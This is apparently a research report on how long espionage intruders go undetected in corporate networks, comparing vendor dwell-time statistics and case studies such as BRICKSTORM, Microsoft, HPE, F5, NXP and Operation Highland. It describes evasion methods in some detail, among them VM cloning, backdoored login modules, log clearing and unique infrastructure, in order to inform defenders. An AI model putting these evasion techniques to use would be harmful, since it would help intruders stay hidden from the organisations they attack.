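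Mandiant and Sophos agree fairly well on how long criminals stay in networks once their definitions are taken into account. Mandiant's median for ransomware is 9 days, and the Sophos response team's median across all types of case is 5 days. Both firms find that intrusions without ransomware last longer, although the difference at Sophos is small. Mandiant's figure could be higher because larger networks may give gangs more to do before they can make a demand.

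### Why IBM's figure is so much longer

The IBM survey's average of 183 days is about 13 times Mandiant's median for how long companies take to notice an intruder, but the two sources don't measure the same thing. A large part of the difference also arises because IBM reports a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise well above the median.

Mandiant does not publish a mean, but its duration bands put it between about 46 days, if every case ended at the start of its band, and about 190 days, if every case lasted to the end. Assuming a value near the middle of each band gives a mean of roughly 100 days. The average for the same 412 cases is therefore 14 days if reported as a median and about 100 days if reported as a mean.

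Many of the breaches in the survey also involved no intruder. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) attributes 51% to malicious or criminal attacks, 26% to human error, such as leaving a database open to the internet, and 23% to IT failures. The 241 days reported in that edition include 60 days spent containing the breach after the organisation had identified it. The article that gives CrowdStrike's breakout time is therefore wrong to describe the 241 days as eight months of an attacker operating inside the network.

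Leaving out accidents would make little difference to the average, however. In the 2025 edition, the mean time to identify a breach was between 162 and 196 days for every cause listed, including employee mistakes, stolen equipment, phishing and malicious insiders. It was 178 days even for denial-of-service attacks, which an organisation should notice almost at once because they flood a website or service with traffic until it stops working.

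The figure for breaches that the attacker disclosed is just as hard to reconcile with case records. In the 2025 edition, these breaches took an average of 183 days to identify (the overall average for 2026 is also 183 days, by coincidence). In Mandiant's data, half of the intrusions that attackers revealed came to light within a week. The difference between a mean and a median cannot explain this gap. For all of these intrusions to average 183 days, the other half would have had to last about a year on average, which makes no sense for attackers who want to be paid.

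The survey probably measures something other than the first sign of trouble. Respondents may be giving the date when their organisation concluded that data had been exposed, which can be long after it noticed an attack, and some may be estimating. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the survey rests on 3,558 interviews, about six per organisation. Response firms instead reconstruct dates from logs and other traces. Interviews can reach organisations that never hired a response firm, but the survey's figures for denial-of-service attacks and malicious insiders barely differ, so they are little help in judging how long a spy could stay undetected.

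The same problem makes changes from year to year hard to interpret. The average time to identify and contain a breach rose from 241 days to 247 in 2026, the first increase since 2021. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that AI-driven and more complex attacks take longer to investigate. But the time to identify a breach rose by only two days, from 181 to 183, while containment took four days longer. With 602 organisations and durations that vary so widely, a two-day change could easily be due to chance.

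The survey's figures are much closer to Mandiant's on how organisations learn of a breach. In the 2025 edition, organisations' own security teams and tools identified 50% of breaches, well-meaning outsiders reported 31%, and attackers disclosed 19%. Mandiant's shares for 2025 were 52%, 34% and 14%. Respondents may remember who told them about a breach better than they remember when it began.

### What the firms sell

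All of these companies sell products or services for detecting or responding to intrusions. Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the kinds of security products its survey favours, but says this does not make the data wrong. Bias is more likely to come from what the companies choose to emphasise than from invented numbers. Evidence of fast attackers and evidence of slow victims both help sell security services, and each firm can choose the measure that makes its own services look most urgent.

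Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, for example, stresses that the fastest attacks became four times as fast in a year. In the fastest 25% of its cases, the time from break-in to data theft fell from 285 minutes to 72, but the median case took two days. Unit 42's advice includes moving security onto a single platform and keeping an incident-response firm on retainer, both of which the company sells.

Sophos presents its shorter median for monitored customers as evidence that monitoring works, which is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Companies usually call in a response team because something has already gone wrong, whereas a case at a monitored customer can begin with an alert about something minor. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without monitoring and include intrusions that the monitoring missed.

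Mandiant has the same commercial interest, and there is no rival figure to check its espionage median of 122 days against. It does not say how many cases that median is based on, but it encountered about 46 espionage groups in 2025, so 50 cases is a reasonable guess. If two-thirds of those cases lasted between about two weeks and two and a half years, chance alone could put the median anywhere from about 60 to 240 days. Even 60 days would be more than six times the median for ransomware.

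## Investigations of whole espionage campaigns

Yearly statistics measure how long intruders stay. Studies of whole campaigns are better evidence of how intruders manage to stay and what they do in that time. In these studies, investigators compare break-ins at several victims that appear to be the work of the same people. Mandiant defines a campaign as a set of "impactful" intrusions in which one attacker or several cooperating attackers pursue a single objective at multiple targets. The best-documented recent example is the BRICKSTORM break-ins, which had an average dwell time of 393 days.

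### What the BRICKSTORM intruders took

Mandiant began responding to these break-ins in March 2025, and Yoder and colleagues described them that September. The victims included law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and software-as-a-service providers, which run programs for their customers over the internet.

The intruders read the email of developers and administrators and, at some victim companies, of people whose work touched on China's economic and intelligence interests. They used an application with permission to open any mailbox in the company, so they did not need each employee's password. They downloaded source code by logging in to internal code repositories with valid credentials.

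CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA*, an account of BRICKSTORM break-ins the firm investigated in 2025, reports that intruders at one victim also downloaded sensitive files about the network engineering and incident response teams. Such files could show an intruder how the network is laid out and how the company would hunt for someone inside it. Administrators' email could show the same things, so the intruders may have stolen some of this material to help them stay longer.

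Yoder and colleagues think the intruders' aims differed by type of victim. At law firms, the intruders mainly wanted information about US national security and international trade. Google's analysts have high confidence that the intruders used software providers to reach customers' data and networks. They are less sure that the intruders took code from technology companies to help find zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. Stolen code would also be useful to a competitor, and investigators can see what an intruder copied but rarely how anyone used it.

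The judgement about software providers has the most direct support. Mandiant describes intruders who broke into one provider, moved from there into an American legal organisation and a US government body, and stole files on national security and trade. CrowdStrike found that the intruders had probably also used one victim's network to probe a government organisation in the Asia-Pacific region.

### What lies behind the 393 days

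Mandiant did not publish the number of victims behind its average, and the available evidence suggests very different totals. The firm found BRICKSTORM in about five of its 2025 investigations. In February 2026, a Mandiant manager told The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, that the firm knew of "less than a dozen" organisations affected by one branch of the campaign, and that its full scale was unknown. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* gives the largest figure, dozens of victims, and dates the earliest attacks back at least three years.

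These counts are compatible, because other firms handled some of the cases and some companies found the backdoor themselves. When the campaign became public, Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, told CyberScoop and other outlets that many organisations would find active or past break-ins once they looked. But the average can include only the victims whose dates Mandiant knew in September 2025, and there may have been very few of them.

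The 393-day average comes from too few cases to compare with the 122-day median for all of Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases. For example, five hypothetical intrusions lasting 20, 60, 122, 400 and 1,363 days would have a median of 122 days and a mean of 393. The intruders behind the two published figures could therefore be equally persistent.

Three individual cases from other investigators suggest that long stays were at least common in this campaign.

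| Investigator | Earliest known access | Discovery or last known access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 11 April 2024 | At least 3 September 2025 | At least 510 days |
| CrowdStrike | Late 2023 | Summer 2025 | About 18 to 22 months |
| Volexity, a US security firm | March 2024 or earlier | September 2025 | At least 18 months |

All three lasted longer than the average, but they are not a representative sample. Investigators tend to publish their most striking cases, and CrowdStrike chose this one from several. The victims are anonymous, so some may already be among Mandiant's.

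Campaign studies are weak evidence of how long espionage usually lasts, for a similar reason. Analysts assembled these cases by searching equipment that companies rarely check for a backdoor designed for long stays. A spy removed in the first week might never have installed it. Searches are also more likely to find intruders who stay for years than those who leave quickly. The 393-day figure is good evidence that a capable group can remain for more than a year inside companies with professional security staff, but it does not show what share of spies manage it.

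### Two days to get in, seventeen months inside

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by the American agencies CISA and NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, contains the most detailed public timeline. The agencies analysed 11 samples of the BRICKSTORM malware and found victims mainly in government and information technology. CISA also investigated one of the break-ins.

On 11 April 2024, the intruders used a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a web page, to enter a server in the outer part of the victim's network. The same day, they copied a database of employees' scrambled passwords. On 12 April they reached the internal network, copied a second such database, and obtained the login of an outside company that managed the victim's computers. They used that login to reach the server that controlled the victim's virtual machines, the simulated computers on which companies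 run much of their software, and installed BRICKSTORM there. They also took cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities to other services.

The intruders therefore had, within two days, much of what they needed to impersonate employees, and they kept their access for about 17 months. A company that noticed them after two weeks would have been too late to protect its passwords, but it would still have denied them more than a year of new files and messages.

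The intrusion may have lasted longer, because the web shell was already on the server on 11 April and the agencies could not determine when or how it got there.

### Why nobody noticed

Yoder and colleagues attribute the long stays to methods that leave little for security software to record. The intruders usually seem to have entered through edge devices, in at least one case by exploiting a zero-day. They then moved to the systems that manage virtual machines. Neither kind of system can run ordinary EDR, and companies often leave the records of both out of central monitoring.

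An intruder who controls such a system can copy an entire server without logging in to it. In at least two cases, the BRICKSTORM intruders copied servers that held passwords and then read the files from the copy. They never switched the copy on, so the security software installed on it never ran. In an example log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder deleted the copy less than half an hour after making it.

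The stolen passwords then made malware less necessary. An intruder who logs in as an administrator does many of the same things as a real one, and alerts on all of those actions would overwhelm the security staff. According to Mandiant, intruders in all four multi-year campaigns in its 2026 edition posed as legitimate users. In the Volexity case, the intruders connected through the victim's own remote-access service and then opened its Microsoft 365 accounts from inside the network, which helped them get around rules that restrict suspicious logins (The Hacker News, June 2026).

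When the BRICKSTORM intruders did use malware, they avoided reusing the same files or the same addresses for the servers that controlled them. Mandiant found none that had been used at more than one victim. Security firms usually help other potential victims by publishing these addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, but a company could search for every published fingerprint and still miss BRICKSTORM. Searches for recurring patterns in the program's code worked better, and several of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by running these searches on their backups.

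The intruders typically worked through one copy of BRICKSTORM and kept two or more in reserve on other devices in case it was found. CISA, NSA and the Cyber Centre found that the program checks whether it is running properly and reinstalls itself if it is not. A company that cleaned one infected device might therefore have removed only part of the intruders' access.

Finally, the intruders removed traces as they went. In another published log, an intruder created an administrator account, used it to install the backdoor, and deleted the account, all within 13 minutes. Ukhanov and colleagues found temporary network connections that intruders had added to virtual machines to reach other systems. CrowdStrike found cleared logs, altered file dates, and unregistered virtual machines that the intruders shut down after use.

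The intruders copied virtual machines mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, when many American staff were asleep. Those hours are 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in New York in summer, and 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. They fit an ordinary Chinese working day, but several other countries share that time zone, and intruders can choose to work at misleading times.

It is harder to tell how much each method contributed, because the investigators had no comparison group of similar spies who did not use it. Equipment without EDR cannot fully explain the long stays, because ransomware gangs also attack such equipment, including the systems that run virtual machines, and are discovered much sooner. The lack of EDR allows a long stay only if the intruder has a reason to remain quiet.

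Yoder and colleagues point out that a network appliance should rarely contact the internet except to fetch updates or send crash reports to its maker, and should rarely log in to an employee's computer. A company that watched for unusual connections and logins of this kind would have had a good chance of noticing the intruders. The 393 days therefore partly reflect how few companies monitored these devices before 2025, and intruders using the same methods may be found sooner at a company that has since started monitoring its appliances.

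### When the logs run out first

The table sets Mandiant's typical retention periods against the average BRICKSTORM stay and the CISA case.

| Type of record | Typical retention | Missing from a 393-day stay | Missing from a 510-day stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed EDR activity | 7 to 30 days | 363 to 386 days | 480 to 503 days |
| Logs at many companies | 90 days | 303 days | 420 days |
| EDR alerts | 180 days or more | Up to 213 days | Up to 330 days |
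| Logs at some companies | 360 days | 33 days | 150 days |

The missing days are always the earliest, which matter most for finding out how the intruder got in. In the CISA case, if a company had kept logs for 360 days, its records would have started only in early September 2024, nearly five months after the intruders copied its passwords.

Investigators can sometimes trace an intrusion back further than the ordinary logs go. CISA dated the intruders' movements in April 2024 to the day, so some traces at that victim must have survived for 17 months. Investigators can use old backups and a little-known Windows record of server logins, which often lasts much longer than the standard logs. Where no such traces survive, the recorded stay is too short, so the true average for BRICKSTORM is probably higher than the published one.

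Lost logs also make an intruder harder to remove. A company that does not know how the intruder got in cannot be sure it has closed that route, which Mandiant warns severely limits confidence in any clean-up. The company may also be unable to tell what the intruder took, so it may have to assume the worst when it informs customers and regulators.

Keeping logs for longer does not help if they leave out important details. One Mandiant client's logs recorded all traffic from part of its internal network to cloud services under a single address. The investigators knew that the intruder controlled some machines in that part of the network but could not separate those machines' traffic from the rest.

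Storing everything for years would be expensive, so Mandiant recommends prioritizing the records investigators most need, such as those showing who logged in, which programs ran, and who opened sensitive systems. It advises companies to send copies to a central store, where an intruder cannot easily erase them, and to raise an alert if any device stops sending. These measures would make a long intrusion easier to reconstruct, but would shorten it only if someone also searched the records.

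### Intruders who came back

The Volexity case shows what can happen after an incomplete clean-up. In September 2025, the firm found BRICKSTORM on a file-storage appliance at an unnamed organisation. It attributed the break-in to a Chinese group it calls VerdantBamboo. The intruders had exploited a flaw in the appliance that the manufacturer did not fix until March 2026.

The intruders returned after the victim had removed them. According to The Hacker News, they used stolen administrator credentials to log in to the organisation's firewall, gave themselves remote access, and installed two more backdoors on a different storage device. One was GRIMBOLT, the program that had replaced BRICKSTORM elsewhere in the campaign. The other was probably a spare in case GRIMBOLT stopped working.

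Volexity then found that the intruders had also broken into the company that managed the victim's computers, and had placed a version of BRICKSTORM on that company's firewall at about the same time as they entered the victim's appliance. Volexity believes that they reached the victim through this provider. The victim could not have found the malware on the provider's firewall by searching its own network.

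Dwell time is also hard to define in this case. The intruders had been in the victim's network for at least 18 months when they were discovered, and they later returned. Counting the return as a new intrusion would add a second, much shorter stay. For the victim, both stays belong to one interrupted period in which the same group could read its files.

Intruders with a supply of unknown flaws can repeat this. The branch of the campaign that Mandiant attributes to UNC6201 exploited a flaw in Dell RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, which companies use to protect and restore virtual machines. Dell had built a fixed password into the product, and anyone who knew it could take control. Ukhanov and colleagues traced the exploitation back to mid-2024. Mandiant identified the flaw only in early 2026, when it examined Dell appliances still communicating with the intruders' servers, and Dell released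 a fix that February.

Even customers who updated the product promptly therefore had no fix to install for about a year and a half. Rich Reece of Mandiant said in The Hacker News that the intruders were probably still active in some networks, including ones that victims had already cleaned. He based this partly on how long the intruders had had to prepare. The published findings do not give the number of such networks.

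### Other multi-year campaigns

Mandiant's 2026 edition describes three more espionage campaigns in which intrusions lasted for years at some victims. Mandiant selected these and UNC6201's campaign for an article about extreme persistence, in a year when its investigations involved 35 campaigns that Google had begun tracking. The four campaigns therefore illustrate the range of methods behind long stays, but they cannot show how common such stays are.

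UNC5807, the Chinese group whose activity largely matches Salt Typhoon's, has probably operated since 2020. It mainly targets telephone and internet companies and enters through flaws in routers and remote-access gateways. Once it controls a device, it uses the device's own traffic-recording functions to capture the logins that administrators send across the network. Mandiant also describes tools that the group built for such equipment. The group's methods resemble those behind BRICKSTORM, but the network equipment can itself be the target because it carries other people's communications.

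UNC1549 is the suspected Iranian group that stayed in some victims' networks for more than two years. It mainly spies on aerospace and defence companies and depends less on network equipment. The group sends targeted phishing emails and often breaks into a supplier first. In one case, it used stolen credentials to log in to a virtual desktop that the victim had set up for an outside vendor. The intruders then got around restrictions on which programs could run there and moved into the main network. Monitoring all edge devices would not necessarily have stopped them, because they came in as a trusted supplier.

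The last campaign is the work of the unnamed, suspected state-sponsored group that erased login records and ran its malware from memory. The campaign went unnoticed for several years, which Mandiant attributes partly to the victims' limited EDR coverage and network logging.

Three of the four campaigns involved suppliers. Google's analysts found that a suspected UNC5221 cluster, UNC5807 and a suspected cluster of APT44, a Russian group, had all broken into service providers to steal data belonging to the providers' customers. An intruder may therefore have been able to enter a customer's network at will for much longer than its dwell time there.

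### One group or several

Investigators broadly agree on how the BRICKSTORM intruders work and on the link to China, but they divide the activity into groups differently.

| Organisation | Name for the BRICKSTORM intruders | Relation to other names |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant | UNC5221 and UNC6201 | Overlapping but separate; neither is the same as Silk Typhoon |
| CrowdStrike | WARP PANDA | The only group that the firm itself has seen using BRICKSTORM |
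| Volexity | VerdantBamboo | Overlaps with UNC5221, WARP PANDA and Microsoft's Clay Typhoon |
| CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre | Chinese state-sponsored actors | No group named |

Google rejects the view, often repeated in press reports, that UNC5221 is another name for Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group. MITRE's *BRICKSTORM* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' tools, links the backdoor to the names UNC6201, UNC5221, WARP PANDA, PunyToad and SYLVANITE, some of which may refer to the same people.

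The firms see different victims and require different amounts of evidence before merging clusters, which would be enough to explain the disagreement. Chinese groups may also share tools or divide the work. The security firm Dragos believes that SYLVANITE breaks into networks and hands its access to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has targeted energy companies. If BRICKSTORM intruders work similarly, one long stay could involve two teams, with the second arriving months after the first.

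The main danger in estimating dwell time is double counting. Adding WARP PANDA's victims to those of UNC5221 and VerdantBamboo could count the same company up to three times. The original account attributed the 393-day average to UNC5221 and related clusters, but Mandiant's 2026 edition attributes it to UNC6201. It is safest to treat the figure as an average for break-ins that involved BRICKSTORM, whichever group was responsible.

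## Case histories of individual companies

Few companies publish records of individual break-ins, which can include details that medians and campaign averages omit, such as which event investigators count as the start and who raised the alarm. Most of the victims below are technology firms whose main assets, like those of frontier AI developers, are code or designs.

### Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

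In 2023 a Russian state-sponsored group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and Mandiant calls APT29, got into the email of two large American technology companies. Microsoft found the intruders in its network after about seven weeks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and business software, learned that they were in its email after they had been stealing data for about seven months.

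Microsoft (2024) dates the first access to late November 2023. The intruders tried a few common passwords on a large number of accounts, a technique called password spraying, and got into an old test account. Its permissions let them open a very small percentage of corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. They copied emails and attached documents. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about their own group, Midnight Blizzard, which could have warned them if the security team was getting close.

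Microsoft's security team detected the intruders on 12 January 2024. If "late November" means the last ten days of the month, the dwell time was 43 to 52 days. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft identified the attack by reviewing its audit logs and activity in Exchange Web Services, which programs use to read mailboxes. This may describe how investigators traced the intruders rather than what first raised suspicion.

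The start date is fairly reliable. Microsoft ties it to a specific event, the password spray, and the seven-week stay was shorter than the 90 days for which many companies keep their logs.

The short stay still did lasting damage. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the intruders had reached source code or AI systems. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that the intruders were using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, and had reached some of the company's source code repositories. Some of the emails contained passwords or similar secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group also stepped up its attacks after Microsoft found it, running up to ten times as many password sprays in February as in January.

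HPE's case is harder to date. HPE told investors in a filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), that it had been notified of the intrusion on 12 December 2023, but it did not say by whom. Microsoft's discovery cannot have prompted the warning, because Microsoft detected its own intruders a month later. HPE's investigation found that the group had been taking data since May from a small percentage of mailboxes, including those of cybersecurity and sales staff. Board Cybersecurity lists the start as 14 May, but HPE gave only the month, so the first known theft came between 195 and 225 days before the December notice. The intruders may have entered before they began to steal data.

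HPE had already learned in June 2023 that someone had copied a limited number of files from its SharePoint system, also starting in May. It brought in outside experts, took steps to remove the intruder, and concluded that the theft had not materially harmed the company. HPE now thinks the two thefts are probably related. The email theft began before the June investigation, so the investigators either missed it or failed to stop it permanently.

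The dwell time in this case was at most 60 days if counted to the June notice, or about seven months if counted to December. The longer figure is more useful for judging what a spy could learn, because the group was still reading email after HPE believed it had dealt with the problem.

HPE also took a long time to work out what the group had taken. *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company* (Thomson, 2025), a letter to Maryland's attorney general on HPE's behalf, states that the company began telling affected individuals on 29 January 2025. That was 414 days after the December 2023 notice.

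The two cases are unusually comparable because they involved the same intruders, similar targets and overlapping dates, yet the intruders stayed about four or five times as long in the other company's network as in Microsoft's. Microsoft studies this group professionally and may have known better what to look for. Luck could also explain much of the difference, since there is only one case from each company.

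Symantec's *Swallowtail* (2026) describes a third Russian case, in which a different group, often called APT28 or Fancy Bear, broke into an unnamed naval shipbuilder in a NATO country. The intruders stole credentials and set up a lasting encrypted connection from their own server into the company's internal network. Symantec found that the intrusion lasted at least two months, which is longer than one of the other two cases and possibly longer than both.

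### F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect traffic at the edge of large networks. The company disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), an investor filing dated 15 October, that it had learned on 9 August of a state-sponsored intruder with "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems. These included the BIG-IP development environment and the platform where its engineers share technical knowledge.

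The intruders copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or disclosed. They also took configuration details for a small percentage of customers. Knowledge of a flaw loses much of its value once the company releases a fix and customers install it, so an intruder gains a lot by staying to see each new flaw as engineers find it.

F5 knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws and found no sign that the intruders had altered its code. It hired the security firms NCC Group and IOActive to check. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, NCC Group had so far found no malicious code or backdoors in its review of the source code.

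F5's filing gives no start date for the intrusion. The commonly cited date, late 2023, comes from a Bloomberg report, carried by Claims Journal (2025), that relies on unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. If they are right, the intruders had been inside for 587 to 678 days, or roughly 19 to 22 months. The same people said that the intruders got in through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against F5's own advice to customers. The intruders then moved to the systems that run virtual machines and used the BRICKSTORM backdoor.

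The start date of the F5 intrusion is plausible but rests on anonymous accounts. The link to China also rests on anonymous accounts, and a Chinese official called it groundless. CrowdStrike's account of BRICKSTORM describes an unnamed victim that had intruders in its network from late 2023 to summer 2025. F5 hired CrowdStrike to help with its response, and the unnamed victim could be F5, so it would be unsafe to count the two cases as separate evidence of long stays.

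One of Bloomberg's sources said that the intruders went almost silent for more than a year after settling in. The source called this a common way to outlast companies' logs, which many delete after about a year. If the intruders were that quiet for at least a year of the roughly 20-month intrusion, they collected little for more than half of it. But a company that has deleted its logs for a period will see little activity in that period even if the intruder was busy. F5's later statement about the flaws refers to an investigation of "available logs", which is consistent with this explanation. The reported silence is therefore weak evidence of patience unless other records survived.

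F5 has also not explained how it found the intruders. The filing uses only the word "learned". In the *Earnings call transcript*, F5's chief executive speaks of "identifying the threat" on 9 August, which could mean either an internal alert or a warning from outside.

F5 has been more open about its weaknesses. Its security chief wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls had been "uneven". F5 has since automated more of its inventory and patching. It also now runs EDR on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network and has begun offering the same software to customers. This addresses the gap that edge devices usually leave in EDR coverage, at least for one manufacturer's products.

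### NXP

NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, had intruders in its network for longer than F5 did, and the case came to light because of a break-in at an airline. According to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, which summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, a Chinese group called Chimera had access to NXP's internal network from late 2017 to early 2020. That could be anywhere from about 24 to 30 months, and van Gerven puts it at a little over two years.

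The group relied heavily on passwords. According to SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack*, it took some from earlier data leaks, guessed others, and changed the phone numbers on accounts to get around the second step of the login.

The intruders took chip designs and other intellectual property from NXP. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of state-sponsored attacks, adds that they monitored employees' communications. The public does not know which designs they took. NXP mentioned the breach in several annual reports and said it expected no material effect on its business. That may be true, but a competitor's gain from stolen designs could take years to show up in sales.

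In September 2019, intruders accessed the reservation systems of Transavia, a KLM airline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. Transavia noticed the intrusion that autumn. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that investigators from Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, found connections between Transavia's systems and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. By then the group had been inside NXP for about two years.

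The intruders had in effect exposed one victim by linking it to another. The BRICKSTORM intruders avoided this, at least in the cases Mandiant saw, by using different servers for each victim. Investigators might also have found Chimera through its other victims; IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant* mentions seven Taiwanese chip companies. A group that wanted only one company's secrets would be less likely to be found this way.

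The end date is better supported than the start date because it follows from the Transavia investigation. NRC dates the start only to late 2017, and the published summaries do not give the evidence for that date. The intruders may have entered earlier if NXP had already lost some of its logs by 2020.

### Operation Highland

The longest of these intrusions lasted nearly ten years. In June 2026 the security firm Sygnia published an investigation, Operation Highland, into a Chinese-linked group it calls Velvet Ant. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describes the unnamed victim as a provider of critical infrastructure, so it may have little in common with a software company, but the case shows how long a skilled group can remain in a network.

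The affected part of the network had no direct connection to the internet. Muncaster calls it "air-gapped", which normally means having no connection to any other network, but the intruders reached it through connected systems. They first took over systems that faced the internet, then used a web server as a bridge to machines deeper inside. This let them collect sensitive data from the isolated part without its machines contacting the internet directly. How they got into the first systems remains unexplained, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*.

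Once inside, the intruders replaced the programs that check passwords on Linux servers with altered copies. Some copies accepted a secret password, and others also recorded real users' passwords as they logged in. The altered programs still worked normally for staff and produced no unusual log entries. Sygnia found nine versions of one component, each built separately, which suggests a group with ample time and money.

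Normal responses to a break-in would not have removed the intruders. If a company resets its passwords while the altered programs are still running, the intruders get the new passwords too (The Hacker News, 2026). Removing the altered programs alone would not have locked the group out either, because it had also set up a separate way to log in without a password.

The estimate of a decade rests on *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) and the Sygnia statements it quotes. An older version of the login software the intruders had altered kept records of passwords and commands, which helped investigators trace the activity back to 2016. The victim's own logs from that year would probably have expired long before the investigation.

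This is good evidence that someone was inside in 2016, but weaker evidence of continuous spying. The intruders could also have arrived earlier. Sygnia's team leader, Chen Tiktin, wrote of a "near-decade of undetected presence", but also of a record of keystrokes "dating back over five years". The published accounts do not show how active the group was in each year, or whether it ever lost access and regained it, but the mixture of older and newer software suggests that someone maintained the access over time.

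Sygnia has not published when the breach was discovered or what prompted the discovery. Muncaster writes that Sygnia discovered it, but a company usually calls in investigators because something already seems wrong.

Removing the group took unusual care, because a faulty replacement for a login program can lock administrators out of a working server. The servers also ran several versions of Linux. Most had no internet access, which should have protected them but slowed the recovery because they could not download clean software. Sygnia therefore rehearsed the work in a laboratory and examined each machine before changing it.

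Sygnia reported two similar cases involving Velvet Ant in 2024. In one, the group hid on a victim's BIG-IP appliances, and in the other, it hid on Cisco network switches. According to The Hacker News, the group tends to move to less closely watched equipment whenever defenders find one of its hiding places.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the cases from shortest to longest. The rows for SolarWinds, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon give only dates from public statements by the company or governments. The SolarWinds row covers the software maker, not the customers who installed its updates. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon are Chinese groups with many victims, so their rows do not describe a single company.

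| Case | First known access | Detection | Time between | Who noticed | Basis for the start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 43 to 52 days | Its own security team | Company's account; fairly sure |
| Naval shipbuilder | Not published | Not published | At least two months | Not published | Symantec gives only a minimum |
| HPE | May 2023 | 12 December 2023 | 195 to 225 days | An unnamed informant | Company filing; date of first theft, not entry |
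| SolarWinds | 4 September 2019 | 12 December 2020 | 465 days | – | – |
| F5 | Late 2023 | 9 August 2025 | 587 to 678 days | Not published | Unnamed people briefed by F5 |
| NXP | Late 2017 | Early 2020 | 24 to 30 months | Investigators at another victim | Newspaper investigation |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or earlier | 2024 | About 3 years or more | – | – |
| Volt Typhoon | Early 2019 or earlier, at some victims | By February 2024 | At least 5 years | – | – |
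| Operation Highland | 2016 or earlier | By June 2026 | Nearly 10 years | Not published | Intruders' own records |

The longer the intruders stayed, the less precisely the start date, and therefore the length of the stay, is known. Microsoft's start date is uncertain by about ten days, HPE's by a month, and F5's and NXP's by up to three months. We would expect this if old records disappear.

### What led to discovery

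Only three of the six cases detailed here have a public account of who discovered the intrusion. Microsoft's own staff found the intruders there, an informant alerted HPE, and investigators working for Transavia uncovered the break-in at NXP. The intruders stayed for a much shorter time at Microsoft than at the other two, but this does not show that internal detection is generally quicker. When a company's staff miss an intruder, the intrusion continues until an outsider notices, so the cases that outsiders report will tend to be longer.

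A government warning may have ended one or more of these intrusions, but no published account attributes a discovery to one. HPE has not said who alerted it, and F5 has not explained how it learned of the intruders. Governments can know about an intrusion from intelligence they do not want to reveal, so a victim may be unable to say where a warning came from. The US Department of Justice allowed F5 to delay its disclosure, but it did so in September, a month after F5 learned of the intrusion, and its decision does not show who discovered the intrusion.

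The clearest case of intruders exposing themselves by mistake is NXP, where the group was discovered through its connections to another victim. Velvet Ant's old records of passwords and commands were also a mistake. They helped investigators establish how long the group had been inside, but there is no evidence that they led to its discovery.

Outside warnings do not help much if the company then looks in too few places. HPE was warned within two months of the first known theft, sooner than the median for espionage in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and hired experts to investigate. But the intruders either kept reading email until at least the second half of the year or lost access and regained it. HPE's case counts as a quick or slow detection depending on which of the two warnings one uses.

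Intruders can also stay a long time in companies with security expertise. F5, which sells security products, had intruders for well over a year, according to Bloomberg. Microsoft, which also sells them, found its intruders in weeks. This difference doesn't reliably show which company had the better security staff, because the intruders hid in different places. F5's intruders reportedly moved to systems that run virtual machines, which most monitoring software does not cover, while Microsoft's read mailboxes in a service that kept audit logs. However, HPE's intruders also read mailboxes in a cloud service, and they stayed for months.

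A company with a strong security team therefore has a real chance of finding a state-sponsored intruder within weeks, but these cases don't provide a reliable estimate of that chance. The success at Microsoft involved only one intrusion, and the same team may have missed others.

### Why famous cases overstate the typical stay

The six cases have a median stay of about 420 days, using the midpoint of each range and the minimum for the shipbuilder. This is more than three times the 122-day median for Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases. Six cases are too few for a precise comparison, but a longer median is expected because long stays make cases more likely to become famous.

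A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose companies detect 80 espionage intrusions after 60 days and 20 after 700 days. Journalists and security firms write about one in 20 of the short cases and half of the long ones, so the public hears of four short cases and ten long ones. The median among the published cases is 700 days, although the median for all 100 is 60.

Investigators have good reasons to publish accounts of long intrusions. Sygnia could teach other companies more by describing Operation Highland than by describing an intruder removed on the third day. It also sells investigations, and a ten-year case advertises them better. But only one of Mandiant's 2025 cases had lasted more than five years. Even if that case was among the firm's perhaps 50 espionage cases, intrusions this long would be only about 2% of them.

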